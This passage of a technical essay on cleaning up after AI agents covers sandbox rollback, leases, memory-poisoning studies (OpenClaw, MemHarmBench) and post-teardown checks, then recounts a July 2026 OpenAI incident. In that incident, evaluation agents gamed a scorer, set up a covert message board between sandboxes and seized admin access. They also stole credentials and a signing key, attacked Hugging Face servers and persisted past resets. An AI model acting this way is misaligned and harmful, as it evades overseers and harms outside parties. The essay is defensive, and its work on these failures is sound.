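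Planarian is designed to restore the sandbox and the outside service together. It copies the sandbox's local state and records where that copy falls in the sequence of requests to the service. All requests pass through a proxy, which records how to undo each one. Before a change to a database, for example, the proxy saves the original rows, and afterwards it records which rows changed. To roll back, Planarian undoes the requests in reverse order and then restores the sandbox. The proxy blocks any request it cannot undo.

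On 50 database tasks, taking a copy after every request and rolling back added 3 percent to the total time. On nine system-administration tasks that involved only local state, Planarian added 1 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary full copies. Undoing mistakes also improved some results. An agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as much within 100 steps when it could return to an earlier point. Part of that gain may come from a change in the game's timing, because the agent also did better when Planarian copied the game without ever rolling it back than when there were no copies.

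These figures measure speed and game scores, not how completely a rollback undoes an agent's work. The prototype can reverse only database changes, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is using the same data. Most of the coding agent's outside actions would be harder to reverse. The proxy could in principle delete a server the agent had rented, but it could not undo the effect of an email that a colleague had already read. Each copy also includes the memory of running programs, which may contain secrets, so teardown has to delete the copies as well as the sandbox.

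### Leases for everything outside

Deleting a sandbox leaves all of the following in place, and they need different remedies.

| Resource | Why it survives | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The cloud provider runs it | A lease that lapses unless someone renews it |
| Stored files | The storage service keeps them | A deletion date on the folder |
| Scheduled job | The scheduler starts it again at each set time | An end date that the scheduler checks before every run |
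| Extra key | The issuer still accepts it | A short lifetime, or revocation |
| Account with an outside company | The company controls it | A person who closes it |

Services that several sandboxes share can survive teardown in the same way, as they did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. A scheduled job or anyone holding a spare key can create a new server after the old one is deleted, so the jobs and keys should be removed first.

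Leases come from research on shared files. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as "a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property" for a limited period. In their system, many computers keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer with a lease on a file can use its copy without checking with the server, because the server will not change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes and cannot give approval, the server can change the file once the lease ends, without having to detect the crash.

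Short leases limit that wait but require more renewals. If a computer reads a file R times a second and a lease lasts t seconds, each renewal covers the read that prompted it and about R × t more. The computer therefore makes 1 / (1 + R × t) as many checks as it would without a lease. Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864, so a ten-second lease cuts the checks to about 10 percent, while a 30-second lease would cut them only to about 4 percent. Gray and Cheriton recommended about ten seconds.

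A rented server can have a longer lease, since nothing urgent is waiting for it to end. Suppose the shop gives each test server a 15-minute lease. The harness renews it every five minutes, but only while the task is open. One afternoon the coding agent's job goes wrong:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:05 | The agent rents a server, with a lease until 2:20 |
| 2:10 | The harness confirms that the task is open and renews the lease until 2:25 |
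| 2:12 | The harness crashes before the agent has shut the server down |
| 2:15 | A separate program finds the dead job and destroys the sandbox, but the server keeps running |
| 2:25 | The lease lapses |
| 2:30 | A cleanup program, which runs every ten minutes, deletes the server |

The server can last at most 25 minutes after its last renewal: 15 for the lease and 10 for the cleanup program. At 50 cents an hour, that costs about 21 cents. Without a lease, a server that nobody noticed for 90 days would cost $1,080. With the lease, even if one task in a hundred strands a server, fewer than 0.01 stranded servers would be running on average, by Little's law.

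The agent's short-lived cloud token does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Once the token expires, the agent can no longer misuse the server, but it cannot shut it down either, so cleanup needs a separate permission. The harness must also be what renews the server's lease, because a server that renewed its own lease would run forever.

### Expiry tags, sweepers and spending caps

Many cloud services have no built-in lease, but a team can make one with an expiry tag and a sweeper. The tag labels a resource with its end time and the task it belongs to. The tag doesn't delete anything itself, so the sweeper, like the cleanup program in the example, regularly lists the resources and deletes those whose end time has passed.

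This arrangement has several weak points. An agent might create a resource without a tag, so the cloud provider's rules should reject any request that lacks one. Keeping all the agents' resources in a separate cloud account also helps, because the sweeper can then delete anything too old, tagged or not. An agent that can edit tags can postpone the deletion of its own resources, so it should not have permission to edit them. If the sweeper stops running, nothing expires and nobody may notice, so a missed run should trigger an alarm.

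A sweeper may also delete something that people are using, perhaps because someone copied an old tag onto a live database. *LeaseGuard* (2026) studies the related risk that an agent with administrator powers might destroy a resource that another agent is still using. Each resource in use has a lease, and a broker checks the lease before it allows a conflicting action. The tests covered five kinds of conflict and two small models. According to the paper, the broker may expose a resource that is still in use if it wrongly concludes that the resource has failed, and it may keep a dead one if its information is out of date. The broker also cannot control commands that bypass it, and renewal over long periods is still an open problem. A sweeper can reduce the harm from its mistakes by stopping a server first and deleting it a day later.

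The sweeper has standing access, including permission to delete resources. The team should limit that access to the agents' account and keep the sweeper's credentials away from the agents.

A spending cap is a cruder limit, but it works even when the team has lost track of which resources exist. Anthropic's *Session operations* describes a cap for its hosted agents that pauses work when a session reaches its budget. Work resumes if someone changes or removes the cap. The cap applies to the session's own costs, so it would presumably not count a server that the agent rented from another company. The team needs a separate cap at the cloud provider to cover that server, and should check whether that cap stops resources or only sends a warning.

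Cheap resources also take a long time to reach a spending cap. A server at 50 cents an hour could run for more than eight days before it reached a $100 limit. A spare key costs nothing, so it would never trigger a cap.

### Defaults on three platforms

Teams that use a hosted service inherit its rules about when sandboxes end. In late 2026, the documentation of three large providers described these defaults:

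| Service | What ends the sandbox | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore, on microVMs | 15 minutes without use, or 8 hours in total | The session, and its files if the customer has added session storage |
| OpenAI's hosted sandboxes | Deletion becomes possible after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals | Published output files |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Deleting the session also deletes its sandbox | Memory stores, credential vaults, skills and uploaded files |

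Each new request resets AWS's 15-minute timer, but nothing can reset the 8-hour one, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. The agent's own code can also postpone the shorter limit by reporting background work, because AWS then counts the session as active (*Use isolated sessions for agents*). The 8-hour limit therefore gives more protection, but it applies only to the microVM. The next request starts another microVM for up to eight more hours, and the session stays valid until the customer deletes the whole agent service. On AWS's larger machines, the customer can raise both limits to 14 days.

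On OpenAI's service, the sandbox receives keep-alive signals even between the user's requests, and customers cannot change the one-hour limit. OpenAI tells developers to delete the session when they have finished. An older OpenAI tool that runs code in containers ends each one after 20 minutes without use. In *What is the best practice for keeping containers alive?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes contacting a container every five minutes to keep it from expiring, though some containers still seemed to end after about 24 hours. If a script can keep resetting an idle limit, the limit works like a refresh token that always succeeds, and only a fixed maximum guarantees an end.

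Customers can also connect OpenAI's agents to their own machines. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns that deleting the session does not stop such a machine, so the customer must stop it separately. A developer who assumes that deleting the session is enough could leave the machine running, much like the coding agent's test server.

On Anthropic's service, a session that finishes its work becomes idle but does not end by itself. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* calls the service "stateful by design" because it stores the sandbox state, the outputs and the session log. Deleting a session removes its sandbox and all of its events. An investigator could use those events to reconstruct what the agent did, so a team that may need them has to copy them before deleting the session. Archiving the session keeps the history and blocks new events. Neither deleting nor archiving a session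 affects the agent's memory stores, so anything the agent wrote there is still available to its next session.

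## Deciding which memories an agent keeps

An agent's notes can outlast its sandbox, and often should. Of everything an agent might carry forward, memory has the strongest case for being kept. No later task needs a forgotten server or a spare key, but a note that one of the payment tests fails at random can save the next agent from hunting for a bug that isn't there.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from skills. A memory is something the agent can look up instead of working out again, and a skill is a stored procedure, such as the traffic-test script, that the agent can follow instead of improvising.

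### How much memory helps

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agent with no memory and with several kinds of memory. The agent ran on deepseek-v4-flash and attempted eight sets of tasks, which included simulated household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, everyday work with apps and customer service for a shop. Each method built its memory once, from the same earlier attempts, and the agent then attempted new tasks.

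| What the agent could consult | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.5 |
| General rules (ExpeL) | 80.3 |
| Reusable workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | 81.6 |
| Reasoning strategies (ReasoningBank) | 81.7 |
| Short lessons | 87.0 |
| The same lessons, linked to records of the attempts they came from | 90.2 |

The three older methods added at most 2.2 points, and in customer service all three did slightly worse than using no memory. The linked lessons helped most on unfamiliar crafting tasks, where the score rose from 56.3 to 81.3.

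Because an average can hide tasks on which memory makes the agent do worse, Lee and colleagues counted how often the agent failed a task that it usually solved without memory. This happened 4.5 percent of the time with the linked lessons and 9.7 percent of the time when they ran the agent again without memory, so some of the failures that look like damage from memory are chance. They also examined 355 failures, across all the methods, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model judge traced 52 percent of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, and most often the item was wrong.

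GitHub has tested memory in real work with its coding agent, Copilot, which proposes changes that developers can accept or reject. According to Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview*, GitHub found that developers accepted 90 percent of the changes when the agent had memory and 83 percent when it did not. GitHub was testing its own product, and acceptance is only a rough measure of quality, but few other comparisons come from everyday use.

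### When rewriting makes notes worse

Many memory systems have the model revise its notes after every few tasks, merging new lessons with old ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this can destroy the benefit of the notes. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles the researchers chose from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The researchers then had it write notes from correct solutions to the same puzzles. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle. When it revised its notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53 percent by the tenth round.

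Four other models did better at first. Each ran in a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own notes over 400 steps of a longer puzzle test.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

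Every model improved and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory, and it had lost more than half of its gain.

Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to the rewriting. The models merged lessons from unrelated tasks, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew overly narrow rules from repeated examples. Agents that could keep the original records of their attempts were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize every one. But raw records keep growing, so an agent that works for years will eventually need summaries.

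More notes can also be worse than fewer. In a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded 64 percent of the time with workflows drawn from 8 earlier attempts, but 20 percent of the time with workflows from 128 attempts, the same as with no memory.

Errors can multiply too, because an agent writes new notes partly from what it reads in old ones. In an experiment in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent's store of records became 99 percent false. Nobody tampered with it after the first step, and the agent produced every later false record from what it had read. Limiting memory therefore doesn't always make an agent less useful, and discarding old summaries may improve it.

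### Six kinds of stored material

What a team should keep depends on what the stored material does. One reasonable scheme, applied to the online shop, looks like this:

| Material | Example | Who should write it | How long it should last | What can go wrong if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the work | One payment test fails at random | The agent, with a note of where it learned this | As long as the source supports it | Someone repairs the test, and the agent ignores a real failure |
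| User preferences | The developer likes short summaries | The user, or the agent once the user confirms | Until the user changes it, with an occasional check | The agent applies an old preference, or stretches it to new situations |
| Open commitments | The colleague still has to review the fix | The software that tracks the task | Until someone finishes or cancels the job | The agent resumes a cancelled job |
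| Reusable skills | The script for the traffic test | The agent, with a test or review before reuse | Until the system it works on changes | An old script damages a changed system |
| Instructions to the agent | Run all the tests before proposing a change | The team | Until the team revises it | One bad rule affects every later task |
| Records of permission | The colleague approved Tuesday's release | The service that enforces the permission | As proof, only while the permission is valid | The agent treats an old approval as a current one |

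One file may contain all six, so the team has to sort each entry by its effect. For example, "Don't ask me before small purchases" is a permission, even if it appears in a list of preferences such as "Keep the summary short."

An agent can safely store facts more freely than other kinds of memory, because a later agent can often check them against the code. Preferences are harder to check, and an agent may not follow one it has stored. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry state across tasks, cites research in which agents usually violated a user's earlier correction even when they had recalled it.

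Commitments belong in a task tracker for a similar reason. In a test described in the survey, agents often failed to recall a stored commitment unless prompted, and they did worse as the text they had to read grew longer. Restoring old state can instead make an agent repeat an action. An agent that restarts from a copy saved before a payment may send the payment again, because the bank treats the slightly reworded request as new.

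Skills and instructions need more care than facts because they have more direct effects. An agent can weigh a recalled fact against other evidence, but a saved script takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. A script that worked when the agent saved it can fail after someone changes the system it depends on. Instructions usually load at the start of every task, so an agent that can edit them can change how all its successors behave.

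### Permission stored as a memory

The shortage of work on authority reported in *Always-On Agents* is part of a larger imbalance. Of the 435 works surveyed, 269 deal with retrieving stored material and 200 with writing it, but only 88 deal with auditing, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rolling back the effects of a bad entry. Authority, at 72, is the rarest of the six properties the survey tracks. None of the works reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it takes. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but its searches deliberately included work on governance, so a narrow search probably doesn't explain the imbalance.

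The survey describes several ways a stored permission can drift. A permission given for one purpose may come to cover another. One user's rights may pass to another user through shared memory. A user's consent may end while the record of it remains, and most systems don't detect this. In the survey's example, a preference for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to buy things without confirmation.

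Summaries can make this drift worse. If a model shortens "the colleague approved Tuesday's release" to "the colleague approves releases", it turns a single approval into a standing one. The same loss of conditions spoiled the puzzle notes, but here it changes which actions the agent treats as permitted.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested whether ordinary conversations can cause such drift without an attacker. They held 24-turn conversations with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory and instructions in files on its owner's computer, and then examined what it had written there. For each changed file, they rated three kinds of change from 0 to 3: weaker rules about authorization (A), broader use of tools (T) and more action without checks (U). The file's score was

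W × (A + T + U) / 3

where W was 3 for core files, such as long-term memory, and 1 or 2 for less influential ones. They added up the scores of all the files, so one core file with the worst rating on every measure would score 9.

Across four models, ordinary conversations produced average scores between 3.90 and 6.66. Adding a malicious message did not raise scores much, with the most harmful version for each model scoring between 4.64 and 7.06. Conversations based on real users' chats scored lower but still produced risky changes. The score measures the contents of the files, not the agent's later behavior, and it often flagged changes that human reviewers considered minor. Even so, an agent can loosen its own rules during friendly conversations without anyone intending it.

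The safest rule is that no memory counts as proof of permission. The service that makes a change should check the agent's current permission just before making it, as in commit-time authorization. A separate log can keep the history of approvals for investigators. A false memory may still lead the agent to try something, but the service will refuse if the permission has ended. *Always-On Agents* also identifies a gap in this protection, which is that the check doesn't stop wrong actions the agent is permitted to take. If the agent is currently allowed to send refunds, a false memory can lead it to send the wrong one, and the service will accept it.

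### Corrupted memory in later sessions

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured what can happen in that gap. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files, using their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. They divided its persistent state into three classes:

- **Knowledge** is long-term memory, including learned facts and the owner's preferences.
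- **Identity** covers the agent's values and operating rules, and its profile of the owner.
- **Capability** is the agent's library of skills, including programs it can run.

The researchers designed 12 harmful outcomes, such as issuing improper refunds, deleting email or sending private records to an outsider. Each model faced 88 cases, 12 with no corruption and 76 in which the researchers corrupted one class of state. In most of the corrupted cases, the request that could trigger the harm came in a later session. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. These are the success rates, averaged over five runs:

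| Corrupted class | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% | 68.3% |

Half of the knowledge cases took place within one conversation, so the knowledge row does not measure lasting memory alone. When Wang and colleagues placed the false material in the long-term memory file beforehand, the harmful action followed in 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant of the four models, but corruption still at least tripled its rate of harmful actions in every class. All four models now have successors, which may be more resistant.

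A security checklist that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consulted before acting cut the success rate of attacks through knowledge to 17.5 percent and through identity to 9.2 percent, but attacks through capability still succeeded 63.8 percent of the time. Programs in the skill library can run without the model reading them, so a checklist for the model cannot stop them. Stored programs therefore need a review before the agent can use them, and they should run in a sandbox.

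A corrupted memory may also leave no visible sign. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 288 cases in *MemHarmBench*. They exposed each agent to a harmful rule, removed the material it came from, and gave the agent a normal task in a new session. When an agent had stored a rule from outside content, the rule changed its later decision in 59 to 76 percent of cases. These rates exclude cases where the agent never stored the rule, so they don't measure how often agents store harmful rules.

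In about 56 percent of the cases with a stored rule, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour. For example, it might produce a complete expense summary that named the wrong recipient. A team that checks only whether agents finish their work would miss these cases.

Deleting the sandbox between the two sessions would not have removed the stored rule. A user can also save such material unknowingly. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studies an agent that reads social content in the background. When users made an ordinary request to save the session, misleading content could enter long-term memory and affect a later session.

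### Review by a person or a program

The most obvious compromise between keeping all of an agent's notes and keeping none is to have a person approve each note before the agent keeps it. Wang and colleagues tested a similar rule by telling the OpenClaw agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its knowledge or identity files. The success rate of harmful changes fell from 87 to 5 percent, but the success rate of legitimate changes also fell, from 100 to about 6 percent.

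The models could not tell good changes from bad ones here. A real owner could have approved the legitimate changes, so this result does not show how well an owner would do. The instruction also relied on the agent to obey it, so software that blocks the write until somebody approves it would be a stronger safeguard.

Another option is to let a second model review the changes. Xu and colleagues built a tool called StateGuard that inspects what an agent has added to its files after each conversation and reverses anything it judges risky. In its strictest version, three models vote on each change. This reduced average harm scores from 4.35–6.42 to 0.03–0.14 and cost less than half a cent per conversation. It missed only 4 to 5 percent of risky changes, but it also reversed 49 to 61 percent of harmless ones.

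Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user about flagged changes instead of reversing them automatically. They have not tested this. Asking would save many useful notes, but more than half of the harmless changes would also prompt a question, and users might soon start approving changes without reading them.

### Owners and expiry dates

GitHub limits Copilot's memory in several other ways. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), a stored fact applies to one repository, the collection of files for a single project, and the repository's owners can review and delete it. GitHub says a preference belongs to the user whose request produced it and affects only that user's later work.

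This kind of ownership keeps a false fact about the shop's checkout code out of other projects and keeps one developer's preferences out of another's work. It doesn't protect people within the same project, who all share the false fact. The comparison of accepted changes tested GitHub's memory system as a whole, so it cannot show how much ownership contributed.

GitHub deletes any fact or preference that Copilot has stored but not used for 28 days. GitHub says the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry. If developers change the code so that a fact no longer matches it, the fact should fail validation and eventually be deleted. However, a false fact that passes validation and is used every week could last indefinitely. Preferences may have no code to check them against, so requiring the user to confirm them on a fixed date would be safer than restarting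 the timer with each use.

### Recorded origin and read-only memory

Recording where each entry came from is the best supported of these compromises. Lee and colleagues gave two agents the same lessons, but only one could open the records behind them. It was told to do so when a lesson was unclear, came from a failed attempt or conflicted with another. That agent scored 3.2 points higher. Wrong or misapplied lessons caused 13 of its failures on tasks it had always solved without memory, compared with 26 for the agent without the records.

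GitHub uses a similar method, storing each fact with citations to the code that supports it. The agent checks these citations before relying on the fact. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false facts whose citations pointed to irrelevant or missing code. In every test case, the agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries. This is encouraging for facts about code, but the expense summary in *MemHarmBench* is a harder case because a rule about whom to pay may have no code to contradict it. Recording that the rule came from an outside document would help only if the harness refused to accept rules from such documents.

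Keeping a conclusion without its source can be worse than keeping nothing. *Always-On Agents* describes an experiment in which an outdated conclusion saved this way did more harm than an empty memory, because the agent could not correct it. Saving the source first fixed the problem.

Read-only memory goes further by preventing the agent from changing what later tasks will load. Lee and colleagues' agent used read-only memory and still scored 10.7 points higher than it did with no memory. They did not compare it with a version that could edit its lessons. The closest test of freezing notes is therefore the one on the 19 puzzles, where accuracy stayed perfect with notes written in one pass but fell when the notes were constantly revised. Read-only memory also brings a new sandbox closer to the clean restart that Ostrovsky and Yung's defence requires, because an intruder in one task cannot leave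 a message for the next.

Until someone updates the notes, the agent cannot learn from its work, and any existing errors remain. The shop could let its agents write suggestions to a separate file, then check them once a week and publish a new read-only version of the notes. The weekly check would cover many notes at once, and the team could return to last week's version if results got worse. None of these studies tested that whole arrangement.

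Deleting a bad entry may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into a summary, a search index or a skill before anyone found it. *Always-On Agents* cites a benchmark of how well memory systems update dependent entries after a change or deletion. The systems scored 3 percent and 1 percent on two of its three kinds of task. If each entry records its origin, the team can at least search for everything that came from the bad one, including copies in places it had not planned to check.

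## Checking what survives teardown, and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Expiry dates on tokens, sandboxes and notes cover only the items that somebody has listed. If an agent has made a second key, or written files to a folder that other sandboxes can open, the teardown software will report success without removing either, so someone has to check what is left. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did a great deal of damage through one shared service that outlasted their sandboxes.

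### Five tests after a job

The shop could run these tests after the coding agent's job:

| Test | What to do | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live credentials | Ask every issuer which tokens, keys and accounts the job used or created | None still works, apart from exceptions the team has approved and dated | Any working credential that no open job explains |
| Ended permission | Use a saved copy of an expired token for one harmless request, then ask for a renewal | Both requests are refused | The service accepts the token, or the issuer replaces it |
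| Processes and resources | List everything that is running or costing money in the agents' account | Every item has an open job and an end date | Anything without an owner |
| Shared storage | Compare every place the agent could write with a copy made before the job | Only the approved results are new | Any other new or changed item, including a name or a setting |
| New agent | Start another agent in a new sandbox and have it search for traces of the old job | It finds only the approved results | It finds anything else |

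A separate program should run the tests, because the agent may not detect or report everything it left behind. The program should also query the credential issuers directly, because the harness's records list only the credentials that the harness requested. A key that the agent created for itself appears only in the issuer's records.

The test for ended permissions has to send a request to the real service, because the service may still accept a token that a settings page shows as expired. A refusal is weak evidence that the permission has ended unless the same request worked during the job. Any permission that still works adds to the residual privilege debt, which should be zero.

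The new-agent test is the only one that can find a channel nobody thought to list. During a trial job, one agent writes a harmless marker phrase wherever it can. After teardown, a second agent searches for the phrase with ordinary permissions. Both agents should run on the same model, since copies tend to make similar choices. In a harder version, the team asks the first agent to leave a message for its successor but doesn't suggest where.

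Some leftovers are legitimate for a short time. In the earlier example, a stranded test server could run for up to 25 minutes after its last renewal, so a check right after teardown could find it even if the lease was working properly. The shop could run the tests immediately after teardown and again half an hour later, and count anything still there the second time as a failure.

Spot checks miss rare leftovers. If one job in a hundred leaves something behind, checking ten random jobs has about a 10 percent chance of finding a case, and checking a hundred has a 63 percent chance. The shop would need about 300 clean jobs, or eight days' work, to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a hundred. The first four tests are quick enough to run automatically on every job. The new-agent test takes a whole run, so the shop might do it weekly and whenever it connects its agents to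 another service.

The team should also check that the tests work, by planting a spare key or an ownerless server and seeing whether the program reports it. When a real test fails, the team should delete the leftover and fix whatever let it survive. For example, if a new agent finds the marker phrase in a shared folder and the team only deletes the phrase, the next agent can write another one until somebody makes the folder read-only.

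### A message board between sandboxes

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks that the company uses to measure what its models can do. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But they could all install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. They could also write to it, and some of them used it as a message board.

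METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

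The agents were trying to pass their tests. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Many agents therefore looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how it worked. They were wrong about what the scorer checked, and could have passed with answers they had already obtained by cheating.

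Even so, the agents began to collect access because it was useful. Wijk and colleagues had an AI tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as showing a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not check these tags carefully. Still, the pattern resembles the accumulation that researchers worry about, and it arose from agents simply trying to finish a task.

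The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board, together covering just over 90 percent of the board's activity that week. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI supplied the data and redacted some details. The dates of the main events are therefore more reliable than the accounts of the agents' goals.

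### Notes that outlived a run

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorized communication between agents often began when one left a note in an outside system, usually as a reminder to itself. Other agents came across the note and realized they could use the same system to collaborate. The first known message dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a file it needed for its task.

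By July the board let agents carry work from one run to another. The agent that founded the main board had a limited budget for the work it could do in its run. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted its findings in a file. After reading them, the second agent skipped an inspection that the founder had already done.

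The successor became one of the board's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The founder continued for a while after the handover, but by then its project could have continued without its sandbox.

Sandbox resets during the week had a similarly limited effect. A reset returned an agent's sandbox and memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent came across messages it did not remember sending. Others appear to have started backing up their notes on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased only about 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board.

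An approaching end also made some agents more willing to take risks. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their tasks but might teach the others something. Some agents left behind scripts that sent information to the board after their own work was finished. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

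This finding suggests that a deadline doesn't make an agent harmless. An agent with ten minutes left has little to lose by acting recklessly, and other agents may benefit if it can pass on what it learns. Most of these experiments would have been pointless without the board, so the remedy is to close that channel rather than lengthen the runs.

### Four interruptions

Four events in July each removed something that the agents were relying on.

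| Date (UTC) | Interruption | What it ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the package service | The earlier board and the agents' administrator access | A service that agents could write to, and a model used to writing there |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many runs stopped at once | The main coordinators' runs | The board, stolen credentials and other agents |
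| July 13 | Hugging Face revoked credentials and cut off network access | The agents' access to Hugging Face | Messages and keys inside OpenAI |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and removed what agents had created | The runs, the board and the agents' accounts | The models, most of which OpenAI shut down by July 23 |

#### The wipe

Heavy use by agents caused an outage on July 4, and OpenAI's responders then found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known route to that access and brought up a new copy at 01:16 UTC on July 6. The rebuild unintentionally erased the board the agents had used to communicate. The people in charge of the response did not yet understand what the board was or why it mattered.

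The new runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. OpenAI's log records the first new write to a message board at 16:01 the next day, and Wijk and colleagues found agents communicating by 17:00, about 20 hours after the runs began. Agents first posted to what became the main board at about 23:00. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

According to OpenAI, none of the old messages survived. But the agents could still write to the service with only the access they needed to install packages, and they were inclined to use it. OpenAI had been training the research model behind most of the activity while agents were using the earlier board. When it reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to that model, it found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

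The incident gives some support to the worry about identical copies, since copies of one model rebuilt a shared channel without any notes telling them how. A wipe can remove information while leaving habits learned in training. If OpenAI had run the new-agent test on the rebuilt service, asking one agent to leave a message and another to find it, it might well have discovered the problem before launching tens of thousands of agents.

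#### The mass stop

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. They belonged to two batches with different starting times. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped. They suspect that an outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together, but the investigators did not examine the ends of those transcripts. The eleven agents that their AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning.

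Activity on the board then fell sharply, as an advocate of short runs would expect, but nobody ran the same evaluation without the stop, and at least one other cause is likely. The attack had produced little that helped with the scorer, and the founder's successor seems to have disengaged before its transcript ended. The stop also removed both coordinators and ordinary agents, so we can't tell whether losing the coordinators mattered more than having fewer agents.

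OpenAI's log shows that the remaining agents collected more Hugging Face credentials on July 12 and copied private source code early on July 13. Later that morning they regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service. By then another agent was coordinating some of the work, and 19 agents had adopted signatures to prove who had written each message. The group was smaller, but it still had the board and could use it to reorganize.

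#### The revocations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised servers and closed the flaws that had let the intruder in. It published this account on July 16, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the intruder's last recorded action in Hugging Face's systems was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team cut network access.

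The transcripts show agents trying their stolen credentials and being refused. One reported on the board that a credential was dead. Another took an error to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. These refusals are better evidence than the decline after the mass stop, because each one links the lost access directly to what the defenders had done. Hugging Face also closed the flaws when it replaced its credentials. Otherwise, the agents could probably have stolen the new ones.

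None of this affected what the agents had left inside OpenAI. On July 9 they had obtained one-year access tokens for the package service, though their later attempts to use them to gain administrator powers failed. On July 13 they stole the key the service used to sign tokens and left a copy in shared storage.

Six days later, in a separate run, agents using a different OpenAI model found the key material and made themselves a new administrator credential. OpenAI notes that they "did not need to maintain a persistent implant" in the service because they could create credentials whenever they wanted. This is an extreme form of residual authority, because the earlier agents' permission passed to a model unconnected to their runs.

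Shorter token lifetimes would not have helped, because anyone with the signing key can sign a new token when the old one expires. The owner has to replace the key, which invalidates every token signed with the old one. A list of live credentials might also have missed the problem, since an issuer may have no record of a token that someone else made with its key. Comparing shared storage before and after the earlier runs had a better chance of finding it.

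### What the cleanup found

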